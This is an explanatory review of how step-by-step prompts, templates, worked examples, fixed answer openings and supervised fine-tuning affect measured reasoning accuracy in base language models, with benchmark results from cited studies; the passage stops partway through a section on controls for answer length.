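# Step-by-step prompting versus supervised fine-tuning for eliciting reasoning from base language models

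## Base models, step-by-step prompts and supervised fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which can be a word, a fragment of a word, a punctuation mark or a line break. To generate text, a program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until it draws an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. Developers first train the network to predict the next token across a huge collection of web pages, books, papers and code, a stage called pretraining. A base model is a model that has had no further training after pretraining.

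Base models often learn a good deal of mathematics in pretraining, yet they may show none of it when a user types in a problem. Two methods can elicit written reasoning from them with fairly few resources. A user can add an instruction to work step by step, without changing the model, or a developer can continue training the model on worked solutions, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

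### What a base model does with a bare question

A base model may continue the text "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 45 rolls; how many are left?" in several ways. It may add more questions, such as "How much does the baker earn if each roll costs 40 cents?", because many arithmetic problems in its training text appear on worksheets. It may write only "27", or the wrong answer "33", and then the next exercise, as an answer key would. Or it may write that 6 × 12 = 72 and 72 − 45 = 27, so 27 rolls are left. These are all sensible continuations of the text, but only the bare "27" and the worked solution answer the question correctly.

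Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue from this that researchers should stop treating a base model's output as an attempt at the right answer. Pretraining pushes a model toward likely text, which includes errors. A good textbook sometimes prints a wrong solution and then explains the mistake, so a base model that continues the word "Answer:" with a wrong option may still be predicting text well. They found such passages in a pretraining corpus of the open Olmo models. This is a strong reason not to infer much from a single wrong reply, but a weaker reason to discount success. A model that solves many-step problems far more often than chance allows has an ability that users can draw on, whether or not pretraining aimed at it.

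Base models vary widely in how often they answer a question rather than just continue the text. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave six base models 500 competition mathematics questions and had GPT-4o-mini sort the replies into answers and continuations. Given only the question, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models always answered, while DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often. DeepSeek-V3-Base and Meta's Llama answered more often when the researchers put suitable text around the question.

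### Prompts, templates and chains of thought

The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to write, and the template is the part that stays the same from question to question. The template that helped Llama and DeepSeek begins by describing a conversation between a user and an assistant, in which the assistant first reasons and then answers. The question follows, and then a marker that opens the assistant's reasoning, so the model's most likely continuation is a piece of reasoning.

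A simpler recent example is the mathematics prompt in *When are likely answers right?* (2026), which ends "Please reason step by step, and put your final answer within" a typesetting command that draws a box around the answer. Base models received this prompt directly, while models with further training received it inside a chat template. Because the input changes along with the weights, a tuned model's advantage over its base may come partly from the template.

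A few-shot prompt includes worked examples, while a zero-shot prompt has none. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known zero-shot instruction, "Let's think step by step". Its method runs the model twice, first to produce the reasoning and then with an added phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", so that a program can find the result. Few-shot prompts do not need the second pass, because their examples also show the model how to end an answer. A few-shot prompt may therefore outperform a zero-shot one only because it shows the model where to put the number.

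A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its final answer. A short chain goes straight through the steps, while a long one also explores, checks and backtracks. The same base model can produce both. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first tokens of Olmo-3-7B's replies and collected 2,000 replies for each opening. Replies that began with "To" read like textbook solutions, and 5% of them contained checking phrases. When the opening was a paragraph break followed by "Okay", 97% did.

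Written steps matter because each one becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model fine-tuned on full solutions solved 20.6% of test problems, compared with 5.2% when it was fine-tuned to output the final answer directly.

### What fine-tuning changes

SFT starts from pairs, each a prompt *x* and a target response *y*. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give the standard objective. For a single pair whose target has *T* tokens, the loss is

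$$\text{loss}(x, y) = -\log p_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) - \dots - \log p_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and each *p*<sub>θ</sub> is the probability the model gives to one target token, given the prompt and the target tokens before it. Training adjusts θ to minimize the average of this loss over the dataset. At each position in the worked solution, this pushes the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The prompt's tokens usually do not count toward the loss.

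Because the loss is logarithmic, training most strongly corrects the target tokens to which the model gives low probability. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, about 44 times as much. If a base model would almost never begin its reply to the baker problem with "First", but would continue correctly after that word, much of the early correction goes into the opening and relatively little into arithmetic. If the model gives the steps themselves low probability, training corrects the steps. The loss has no term for correctness, so training on a solution with a wrong sum in the middle makes that wrong sum more probable.

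Instruction tuning is SFT on a broad mix of requests and good responses, and it turns a base model into one that routinely answers requests. In reasoning SFT, the target is a chain of thought followed by a final answer. Yu and colleagues write that long targets of this kind compel a model to internalise genuine problem-solving, but the objective alone does not guarantee that. A model could lower the loss by copying the traces' style, such as their openings, checking phrases and layout, and only experiments can show whether it learns more than that.

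Some developers use supervised fine-tuning only to teach a model how to present its reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) needed solutions with one step per line so that people could grade each step. They generated solutions from the base model with a few-shot prompt, kept those with the right final answer, and fine-tuned on them for a single pass through the data. They write that the fine-tuning was meant to teach the format, not new skills.

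In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely, without using a teacher's solution or a fixed target. RL is relevant to comparing prompting and SFT partly because many of the cleanest before-and-after measurements on base models come from RL studies.

Unlike both kinds of training, a prompt changes only *x*. It leaves the weights θ as they were, so its effect ends when the prompt is removed. Fine-tuning changes θ, and with it the response to every prompt, including prompts unrelated to the training data. It can therefore add a skill or damage one the model already has.

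### Scores and tests

The usual score is pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct, averaged over a test's problems. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. For a single problem that the model solves with probability *p* per attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, but this formula does not generally hold for averages over a whole test. For example, two models could both score 21% at pass@1. If the first always solves the same 21% of the problems and never the others, its pass@10 is still 21%. If the second has a 21% chance on every problem, its pass@10 is about 91%. The second model can solve many problems that it usually gets wrong on a single attempt, so a method that only makes its correct answers more frequent could help it a great deal.

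In practice, researchers draw *n* samples, count the *c* correct ones and compute the chance that *k* of the *n*, picked without replacement, are all wrong. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced this estimate because plugging the observed pass@1 into the formula above gives figures that are consistently too low.

With a large *k*, a model can also succeed by luck. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) read the chains of thought behind the base model's correct answers to grade-school problems on which its accuracy was above zero but under 5%. Of 25 such problems, 24 had at least one sample with valid reasoning, so luck explained little there. On multiple-choice tests with four options, however, blind guessing gives a pass@10 of 94%.

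Six tests come up repeatedly in research on both methods:

- **GSM8K** holds about 8,500 grade-school word problems, some 1,000 of them for testing, and each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues released it.
- **MATH-500** is a 500-problem remainder of a larger test of competition mathematics. Lightman and colleagues moved the other 4,500 test problems into their training data.
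- **AIME** is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for secondary-school students whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. One year's two papers come to 30 problems, so a single problem is worth more than three points.
- **GPQA** has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in the field score 65%, while skilled outsiders with web access score 34%. Its hardest 198 questions form the Diamond subset.
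- **LiveCodeBench**, from Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, collects programming-contest problems with their release dates, so that evaluators can restrict a test to problems newer than the model. Hidden test cases decide whether a program passes.
- **IFEval**, from Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. It measures no reasoning at all, which makes it useful for spotting what reasoning SFT breaks.

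### Answer format and problem-solving ability

A grader has to find an answer before it can mark it. If every reply without a readable answer scores zero, then

**measured accuracy = P(usable format) × P(correct given usable format).**

A hypothetical example shows how much answer format can affect measured accuracy. Suppose a base model gives a readable answer 30% of the time, and 70% of those answers are right. Its measured accuracy is 0.30 × 0.70 = 21%. If training raises the share of readable answers to 95% and changes nothing else, accuracy more than triples to 0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5%, although the model is no better at mathematics. If training also makes the model worse, so that only 60% of readable answers are right, accuracy is 0.95 × 0.60 = 57%, which still looks like a large gain in a results table.

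Gains reported for real models can also come largely from answer format. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) scored the same outputs from base models and their RL-trained successors twice, once with publicly available answer-reading programs and once with a program that accepts an answer either in a box or in plain text. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public programs and 4.0 with the more tolerant one. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, 82% of the reported gain came from answer format.

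The share of the gain that comes from format varies widely. Lyu found almost no format gain on a 32-billion-parameter pair. The format gain was also close to none on GSM8K and MATH-500 when the grader extracted the last boxed answer, because both the base and the trained models boxed nearly all their readable answers. Yet *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes models whose MATH-500 accuracy rose 13 points under strict marking and only 3 under lenient marking after RL on GSM8K. The results most likely differ because the second study rewarded a format with special tags, which base models have less reason to write unprompted than a boxed mathematics result. Both studies concern RL, and they show that format can account for most of a gain but not how often it does so after SFT.

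The first factor also depends on more than the model. *Cascaded Information Disclosure for Generalized Evaluation of Problem Solving Capabilities* (2025) reports that a widely used testing program failed to read more than 40% of the answers from Google's Gemma2-9B and 30% of those from Llama-3.1-8B, against 2 to 5% for the Qwen models. A ranking of the three families by the program's scores would partly reflect how well each family's answers suited the program.

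The second factor, P(correct given usable format), also needs care because it covers only the readable replies. Suppose the invented model's test has an easy half, where 50% of replies are readable and 80% of those are right, and a hard half, where the figures are 10% and 20%. Overall, 30% of replies are again readable and 70% of those are right. If training makes 95% of replies readable on both halves and changes nothing else, the second factor falls to 50%. It falls because hard problems now make up a larger share of the readable replies, although the model has not got worse at any problem. A drop in this factor is therefore weak evidence of damage unless both figures are computed on the same problems.

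An instruction to box the answer obviously affects the first factor. An instruction to reason step by step might affect either one. It can get the model to answer the question instead of drifting into more questions, and it can get the model to work through steps that lead to a correct answer instead of giving a number immediately. SFT can raise both factors, or raise the first while lowering the second. Interpreting a reported improvement therefore requires knowing which factor changed.

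## Experiments that change only the prompt

The simplest way to test what a prompt can elicit from a model is to keep the weights fixed and give the model the same problems with different surrounding text. If nothing else differs between runs, a difference in score comes from the text or from chance. Such experiments take little compute, and researchers have run many of them since 2022.

### "Let's think step by step"

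Kojima and colleagues prompt the model twice. The first prompt puts "Let's think step by step" after the "A" that opens the answer, and the second ends with a phrase to elicit the final answer. The comparison run skips the reasoning and puts that phrase directly after the question. Adding the reasoning step raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of 600 multi-step arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

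Answer format explains little of this. The prompt in the comparison run also ended with a phrase that calls for a number, so the grader should nearly always have had one to read. Accuracy on MultiArith reached only 33.8% even when the question followed eight solved problems with bare answers, which show the format clearly, so most of the gain must have come from the steps.

On some of the other tests, the gain came from the format. StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions, and its headline gain is from 12.7% to 54.8%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so a score of 12.7% almost certainly means that most replies contained no readable yes or no. When the closing phrase was a plain "The answer is", the comparison run scored 54.3% and the step-by-step run 52.3%, so the whole gain had come from the wording of the closing phrase.

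The wording of the step-by-step phrase matters too. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 phrases on MultiArith:

- "Let's think step by step." came top with 78.7%, and the single word "First," got 77.3%.
- "Let's think" alone got 57.5%, so cutting three words cost 21 points.
- "The answer is after the proof." got 45.7%.
- "Don't think. Just feel." got 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%, about the same as no phrase at all.

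The top two differ by eight problems out of 600, which is probably noise. That "First," does nearly as well suggests that the phrase works largely as the start of an answer. It comes after the letter A in the prompt, so the model is continuing an answer rather than following an instruction.

The researchers also read a sample of the model's reasoning chains for MultiArith. Of 50 right answers, 47 rested on correct reasoning, so the model was generally not reaching them by luck. When it got a problem wrong, it had often found the right answer and then taken an unnecessary step. In a problem about a restaurant where children eat free, the model correctly calculated that seven adults at $5 each cost $35, then added the eight children to get 43.

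All the figures so far come from text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that had already been instruction-tuned. They are therefore not evidence about base models, although people often cite them that way. Kojima and colleagues also tested base models and got quite different results.

| Model (accuracy on MultiArith, %) | Question only | Step-by-step phrase | Eight worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 6.7B, base | 1.5 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
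| GPT-3 175B, base | 3.3 | 19.0 | 44.3 |
| text-davinci-001, instruction-tuned | 8.0 | 47.8 | 36.8 |
| text-davinci-002, instruction-tuned | 17.7 | 78.7 | 93.0 |

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the score of the largest GPT-3 base model by 16 points, compared with 61 for text-davinci-002. Worked examples did more than twice as well as the phrase on the GPT-3 base model. Smaller base models, including GPT-2, GPT-J and the 13-billion-parameter OPT, scored under 4% with or without it. On GSM8K, the phrase raised the 540-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM, also a base model, from 12.5% to 43.0%. The 62-billion version rose from 7.0% to 10.5%, and the 8-billion version hardly changed. In 2022, only very large base models responded strongly to a zero-shot prompt.

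Even these base-model scores benefited somewhat from the set-up. The researchers stopped every model outside the InstructGPT family when it wrote "Q:", because the models otherwise continued with new questions and answers. They also cut replies at 128 tokens (256 for PaLM), which leaves little room for a problem with many steps.

The same work also includes a comparison with a fine-tuned model. Text-davinci-002 with the phrase scored 40.7% on GSM8K, while a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 33%, a figure from earlier work. Both models had been fine-tuned, text-davinci-002 on a broader mix of data, so the result doesn't show that prompting alone beats fine-tuning.

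The effect of step-by-step prompting also depends on the kind of problem. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, adding "Let's think step by step" lowered text-davinci-002's accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) pooled results from more than 100 papers, ran 14 models on 20 datasets, and found strong benefits from chain-of-thought prompting mainly in mathematics and logic.

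### Templates and the bare question

In 2025, Liu and colleagues returned to the question, testing only base models under three prompt conditions. The R1 template, which DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, is the conversation between a user and an assistant that helped the Llama and DeepSeek models answer. The Qwen template wraps the question in the chat markers that Alibaba uses for its tuned models and adds a system message asking for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer. In the third condition, the model gets only the question.

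The Qwen2.5 models answered every question when prompted without a template but answered less reliably with one, while Llama and DeepSeek answered more reliably with a template. These answering rates count any reply that tackles the problem, right or wrong, so they measure a precondition for the first factor in the accuracy formula, not the factor itself. With their best template and eight attempts per problem, all six base models found correct answers, and the Qwen2.5 models outperformed even the much larger DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 685 billion parameters.

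For two of the Qwen models, both specialised in mathematics, Liu and colleagues also measured accuracy under every prompt.

| Prompt (accuracy, %) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mean of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 21.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen template | 33.0 | 50.6 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples | 50.4 | 61.6 | 23.8 |
| Question only | 61.8 | 69.0 | 38.2 |

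Within each column, the weights are the same and only the prompt changes. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 345 of the 500 MATH-500 problems when given only the question, and none when the question was placed in the R1 template.

Neither factor in the accuracy formula can exceed 1, so a score of 69.0% on the bare question means that both were at least 0.69. With the R1 template the score is zero, so either no reply held a readable answer or all the readable answers were wrong. Liu and colleagues published only the product of the two factors, so we can't tell which from their table. The first seems more likely, because MATH-500 has plenty of easy problems, and a model that gave readable answers to even a tenth of the test would surely have got a few of them right.

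With the R1 template, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scores 21.2% and the larger model scores 0.0%. The larger model scores higher in every other row of the table, so testing with only the R1 template would misleadingly suggest that the smaller model is better at math.

Prompting with four worked examples, for years the standard way to test a base model, also did worse than using no template. It lowered the larger model's score by 7 points on MATH-500 and its mean score on five tests by 14. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained these models on questions followed directly by answers, in which case a bare question would be the format closest to their training data. The prompt experiment alone cannot confirm this.

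The table does show how much a reported training gain depends on the prompt used for the "before" measurement. If fine-tuning brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 75% on MATH-500, the gain would be 75 points measured against the R1 template but only 6 against the bare question. In Liu and colleagues' own RL experiments on the smaller model, different templates gave very different starting scores, yet with suitable training questions all the runs ended at an average of about 40%. They concluded that a badly matched template first destroys ability and RL then rebuilds it, and they advise more caution about huge gains from RL.

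### Why a prompt score is a lower bound

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the model could already solve any problem it solves under some prompt. Its score is therefore a lower bound on its ability, and trying more prompts can only raise that bound. If a model scores 61.6% with four worked examples and 69.0% with the bare question, its ability is at least 69.0%, and somewhat higher if it solved some problems only with the examples. These experiments can't establish an upper limit, because there is always another prompt to try.

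Some things can push the bound too high. Guessing gets some multiple-choice questions right, and a model may have seen a public test problem and its answer during pretraining. Choosing the best of many prompts by their scores on a test, then reporting the best score, also inflates the result slightly, because some of that prompt's advantage may be luck.

Worked examples are a borderline case, since they put information into the prompt that the model may lack. Kojima and colleagues tested how much of their effect comes from information and how much from format. They gave text-davinci-002 examples from CommonsenseQA before asking it questions from AQUA-RAT, a multiple-choice algebra test. Accuracy rose from 22.4% with no examples to 31.9%, compared with 39.0% with algebra examples. The CommonsenseQA examples shared only the multiple-choice format with the test, yet they produced more than half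 of the gain that algebra examples did. On MultiArith, where the answer is a number, the same CommonsenseQA examples brought accuracy to only 27.0%, while arithmetic examples brought it to 88.2%.

A low score is much weaker evidence about a model's ability than a high one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 0.0% shows that one bad result under one prompt is almost no evidence at all. Bad results under several quite different prompts are better evidence, but not proof. The 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 in the first table scored 1.5% on the question alone, 2.3% with the phrase, 4.0% with eight bare answers and 6.3% with eight worked examples. These scores suggest that the model cannot solve arithmetic word problems, yet the fine-tuned GPT-3 of Cobbe and colleagues, which is nearly the same size, solved about a fifth of GSM8K, a harder test. Fine-tuning may have taught the model something it lacked, or it may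 have drawn out an ability that the four prompts did not. Prompt experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### How developers test base models in late 2026

Most of the scores that developers publish for a base model depend on the choice of prompt. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the technical report for an 80-billion-parameter base model, describes in unusual detail how the Russian company tested its model against competing open models.

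For ordinary tests, Yandex puts worked examples in the prompt, usually five, or one for programming. On MATH-500, examples with longer written reasoning generally raised scores, although the effect varied by model. The team chose examples that gave strong results across several models. A second language model marks the MATH-500 answers, which should remove much of the answer-format problem.

For hard problems, Yandex gives the model no worked examples and lets it write at any length. Competition problems need long reasoning, and Yandex found that examples can constrain how long a model reasons. It scores the model by pass@8 or pass@32. Taking many attempts also makes up for formatting errors, which base models still often make, and for large variation between samples.

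This works for some families and fails for others. On LiveCodeBench, the programming-contest test, Yandex reports both kinds of prompt.

| Base model (LiveCodeBench pass@1, %) | One worked example | No example |
|---|---|---|
| AliceAI, 80B | 50.5 | 60.4 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.5, 35B | 50.4 | 51.9 |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super, 120B | 50.4 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 284B | 38.1 | close to zero |

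Yandex also changed the sampling settings between the two columns, so the comparison is not perfectly clean. It always took the most likely token with the example and sampled randomly without it. But the differences are too large to be explained by that alone. With one example, three of the models score within 0.1 points of each other. Without it, their scores span 26 points, so which one looks best at programming depends on the prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base would look incapable from its zero-shot score, but it scored 38.1% with the example. GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Zhipu, also did much worse without examples. The DeepSeek result fits what Liu and colleagues saw in the previous generation, where DeepSeek-V3-Base was the model least inclined to answer a bare question.

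Yandex also has the best evidence on how training changes a model's need for examples. It tested its own model before and after the last stage of pretraining, which used 280 billion tokens of reasoning traces and records of models using tools. The measure here is pass@5, again on LiveCodeBench. Before that stage, adding one worked example to the prompt raised the share of problems solved from 37.1% to 63.1%. Afterwards, adding one lowered it from 80.9% to 69.0%.

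The advice on how to prompt this model thus reversed during pretraining, though both versions are base models by the usual definition. Presumably the later version had a longer and better method for such problems than the one in the example, so the example made its results worse. The label "base model" is therefore a poor guide to which prompt will work. The data used late in pretraining is a better guide, at least in this case.

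Worked examples can also teach a model unintended patterns. Yandex asked a version of its model how old various Russian writers were. For the poet Lermontov, it answered 26 years, with his dates in brackets. When the prompt began with an example giving Pushkin's year of birth, the model answered "1814", the year Lermontov was born, although the question still asked for an age. When the examples contained no dates, it answered 26 years again. The effect went away after Yandex retrained the model on question-and-answer data with more varied wording. The experiment tested recall rather than reasoning, but a terse worked solution might shorten the model's own solutions in the same way.

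### Instruction-tuned models

The step-by-step phrase generally matters less for instruction-tuned models than for base models, as one would expect. Worked examples, which clearly helped base models, often hinder instruction-tuned ones.

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether worked examples improve prompts that already ask for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer. They used instruction-tuned Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral models on GSM8K and the MATH test. The examples seemed to help at first because widely used grading programs took the last number in a GSM8K reply as the answer. Zero-shot replies put their answers in a box, and the programs sometimes marked correct ones wrong. When the researchers graded the boxed answers instead, the zero-shot prompt beat every prompt with examples, although the prompts with examples were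 still graded the old way.

Cheng and colleagues then tested what the examples had contributed under the old grading by replacing parts of them with "xxx". Scores fell as they replaced more, but examples that kept only the closing phrase "So the answer is" still helped. Examples made entirely of "xxx" did no better than no examples, so the examples had mostly been showing the models how to end their answers.

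With the grading fixed, Cheng and colleagues tried seven ways of choosing eight examples from the training data, five of them published selection methods. Most matched the zero-shot prompt or did worse, and the gains the team examined from varying the number of examples were around 0.2 points. Examples written by the stronger models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max beat ordinary examples and, in a few settings, the zero-shot prompt, but not reliably. Examples did significantly improve the scores of weak or old models (Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and the first-generation Qwen-7B) even under the fixed grading, apparently by supplying steps that these models had trouble producing alone.

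Cheng and colleagues argue that examples do little for strong models because the models ignore them, since replacing half of the words in the examples with "XXX" usually changed little. Their explanation may hold for their prompts, but it cannot be general, because examples can also lower a model's accuracy. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, found that Mathstral-7B, a mathematics model from Mistral, scored 83.8% on GSM8K from the question alone and at most 74.2% with examples from the GSM8K training set.

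The better explanation is that the examples' style differs from the model's own. GSM8K's solutions are terse, and a model that copies them writes shorter reasoning than it would by itself. When Pushkin and colleagues combined the step-by-step phrase with examples that Mathstral had written, the loss in accuracy nearly vanished, with the model reaching 85.5%, against 86.1% for the phrase with no examples.

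"Let's think step by step" added 2.3 points for both Mathstral (83.8% to 86.1%) and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (88.6% to 90.9%), but 14 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (67.3% to 81.4%). The likely reason is that without the phrase, Llama sometimes states an answer first and justifies it afterwards. In one problem about mixing drinks, it first answered 16 litres, worked its way to the correct 15, and then went wrong again. The phrase makes Llama begin with the working, which Mathstral does anyway, so Mathstral gains less. The gain in effect measures how often a model would otherwise skip the steps, and is a poor measure of how good the model is at mathematics.

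The same experiments clearly illustrate the accuracy formula. Pushkin and colleagues graded the Qwen solutions in two ways. The first used a program that looked for the special mark GSM8K puts before a final answer. By that measure, Qwen scored 3.0% with one worked example in the prompt and 81.1% with sixteen. The gain came from the first factor, the share of replies with a readable answer, which rose from 3.5% to 95.4%. The second factor, accuracy among those readable replies, barely changed, going from about 86% to about 85%. The other method asked the model to state its final answer as a number. Graded that way, the same solutions scored 86.9% with one example and 84.5% with sixteen.

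Worked examples do not help all newer models. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (Manik and Wang, 2026) tested seven models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Phi-4 families with three prompts. The first gave the question and a format rule, the second added a request for reasoning, and the third added worked examples. On GSM8K, the largest Gemma scored 79.4% without examples and 68.1% with them, while both Qwen3 models did best with examples, at 81.9% and 80.7%. On the easier MATH problems, examples raised the small Gemma-4-E4B from 63.0% to 69.3% but lowered the largest Gemma from 69.3% to 57.1%. Each score is based on 238 problems and has a margin of error of about five points either way, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence of a difference, but the largest Gemma's losses of 11 and 12 points are probably real.

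Manik and Wang's 512-token limit on GSM8K replies may explain part of Qwen3's preference for examples. Qwen3 models can write much longer chains of reasoning, and short worked examples may have kept their replies brief enough to finish. That is a guess, but the limit almost certainly hurt Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model trained specifically to reason. Under all three prompts, 96% to 98% of its GSM8K replies had no readable final answer, and nearly all of them contained a thinking trace. Manik and Wang say the model did not work properly with their testing set-up and warn against reading the result as a measure of mathematical ability. They did not rerun the model with a higher limit, so it is unclear how many of the traces were unfinished.

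## Experiments that change how the answer is sampled or begun

With prompt experiments, it is hard to distinguish what a prompt teaches a model from what it elicits, so several groups have kept the weights and prompt fixed and changed how the answer is generated. They fixed the answer's first tokens, tried several different first tokens, or resampled parts of the answer. A word like "Okay" contains no mathematics, so if a model solves more problems when its answer begins with that word, the extra solutions must come from the model.

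The fullest study of this kind is by Wang and colleagues, who split the probability of an answer in two. For a prompt *x*, an opening *c* of one or two tokens and a continuation *y*,

$$p_\theta(c, y \mid x) = p_\theta(c \mid x) \times p_\theta(y \mid x, c)$$

The first factor is the chance that the model begins this way, and the second is the chance of what follows that opening. A model may reason well after a good opening but seldom produce one. If the researchers write the opening themselves and let the model continue, they can measure the second factor directly.

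They had reason to suspect that a reply's opening affected its accuracy. Olmo-3-7B usually started its replies to MATH-500 by adding the full stop that the prompt had left off. In 29% of replies it then left a blank line, and 72% of those replies were right. In 56% it only started a new line, and 25% of those were right. On the 340 problems where the model gave both kinds of reply, those with the blank line were right 47 percentage points more often, so the gap probably doesn't arise just because easy problems attract blank lines.

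The prompt in this experiment already included "Solve the following math problem step by step", and the one for Qwen included "Please reason step by step", so the baseline scores below are for models given the usual instruction.

### Choosing an opening without an answer key

The search for an opening does not use the correct answers to the training problems. A beam search first finds likely openings by keeping the 40 most probable first tokens, extending each by one more token and again keeping the most probable results. It averages the probabilities over 100 training problems and retains 20 openings. The model then writes 16 continuations of each opening for each of 30 training problems, and the search selects the opening whose final answers agree most.

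The measure of agreement is entropy. If a fraction *p̂*(*a*) of the 16 replies gives the answer *a*, then

$$H = -\sum_a \hat{p}(a) \log_2 \hat{p}(a)$$

If all 16 replies to the baker problem are 27, *H* is 0. If eight are 27 and eight are 33, *H* is 1 bit, and if all 16 differ, *H* is 4 bits. Olmo's winning opening (the missing full stop, a paragraph break and "Okay") averaged 0.44 bits, compared with 1.46 for replies with no fixed opening. Qwen3-14B's winning opening was "Alright" followed by a comma.

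To check the method, Wang and colleagues used the answer key to score 500 two-token openings for Olmo. The opening they had chosen without the key ranked eighth, 1.1 points below the best.

Agreement can mislead, though, because the program counts missing answers as the same answer, so an opening that produces no answers can look unanimous. The researchers discard openings with far more missing answers than the baseline, but one that made Olmo restate the problem still ranked fifth of 20, with 6% accuracy.

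### What a fixed opening does to accuracy

Wang and colleagues compared each base model with a version trained directly with RL, without SFT first. They used the developer's own RL release for Olmo and trained the RL version of Qwen themselves. HumanEval, in the last row, is a set of 164 short programming problems.

| Test (pass@1, %) | Olmo-3-7B | With opening | After RL | Qwen3-14B | With opening | After RL |
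|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| HumanEval | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |

On MATH-500, a two-token opening did as much as RL for both models. On GSM8K, the opening seems to beat RL by 25 points for Olmo, but that lead should not count for much. The RL-trained Olmo scores 75% on competition problems and only 60% on grade-school ones, so it probably has some trouble with how it answers the easy problems. On AIME, the RL-trained Olmo is clearly ahead, including on the 2025 papers (30.0% to 22.7%), so RL seems to help Olmo on hard problems in a way that the opening does not.

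Without the fixed opening, Olmo solved 94.0% of MATH-500 problems at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16), and with the opening it solved 95.4%. Ordinary sampling could already find nearly all the solutions, so the gain came mostly from finding them more often. On AIME 2024, however, the opening raised Qwen3-14B's pass@16 from 37.9% to 61.5%, or about seven more problems solved.

Different openings lead Olmo to quite different kinds of reply:

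| Opening (Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500) | Accuracy, % | Median length, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None fixed | 41.5 | 740 |
| Paragraph break, "Okay" | 76.9 | 1,488 |
| Paragraph break, "To" | 56.7 | 368 |
| Paragraph break, "Answer" | 17.2 | 5 |
| New line, "Problem" | 6.3 | 722 |

Both factors of measured accuracy affect these results. Replies that begin "Answer" always contain an answer line that can be graded, but they skip the steps and are usually wrong. Replies that begin "Problem" tend to restate the question and list some steps without calculating anything, and only 18% have an answer line. Without a fixed opening, Olmo gives both kinds of reply often enough to fail many problems that it can solve.

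The long, self-checking chains that follow "Okay" score 20 points higher than the short textbook solutions that follow "To". So getting the model to show its steps accounts for some of the gain, and getting it to write the longer kind of reasoning accounts for more.

An opening can work without describing reasoning. The researchers also ran GEPA, a program that improves prompts by trial and error, and gave it the answer key and a second language model to propose revisions. For Olmo, GEPA produced "Let's analyze the problem carefully.", which reached 67.0%. For Qwen, it produced 64 tokens of advice about working carefully and methodically, which reached 79.3%. The two-token openings scored higher on both models. The researchers ran GEPA once per model, so a longer search might have closed the gap.

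### Longer answers, random words and late insertions

With "Okay", Olmo's mean reply grew from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700, so the effect might come only from the model writing more. Wang and colleagues ran several controls for this.

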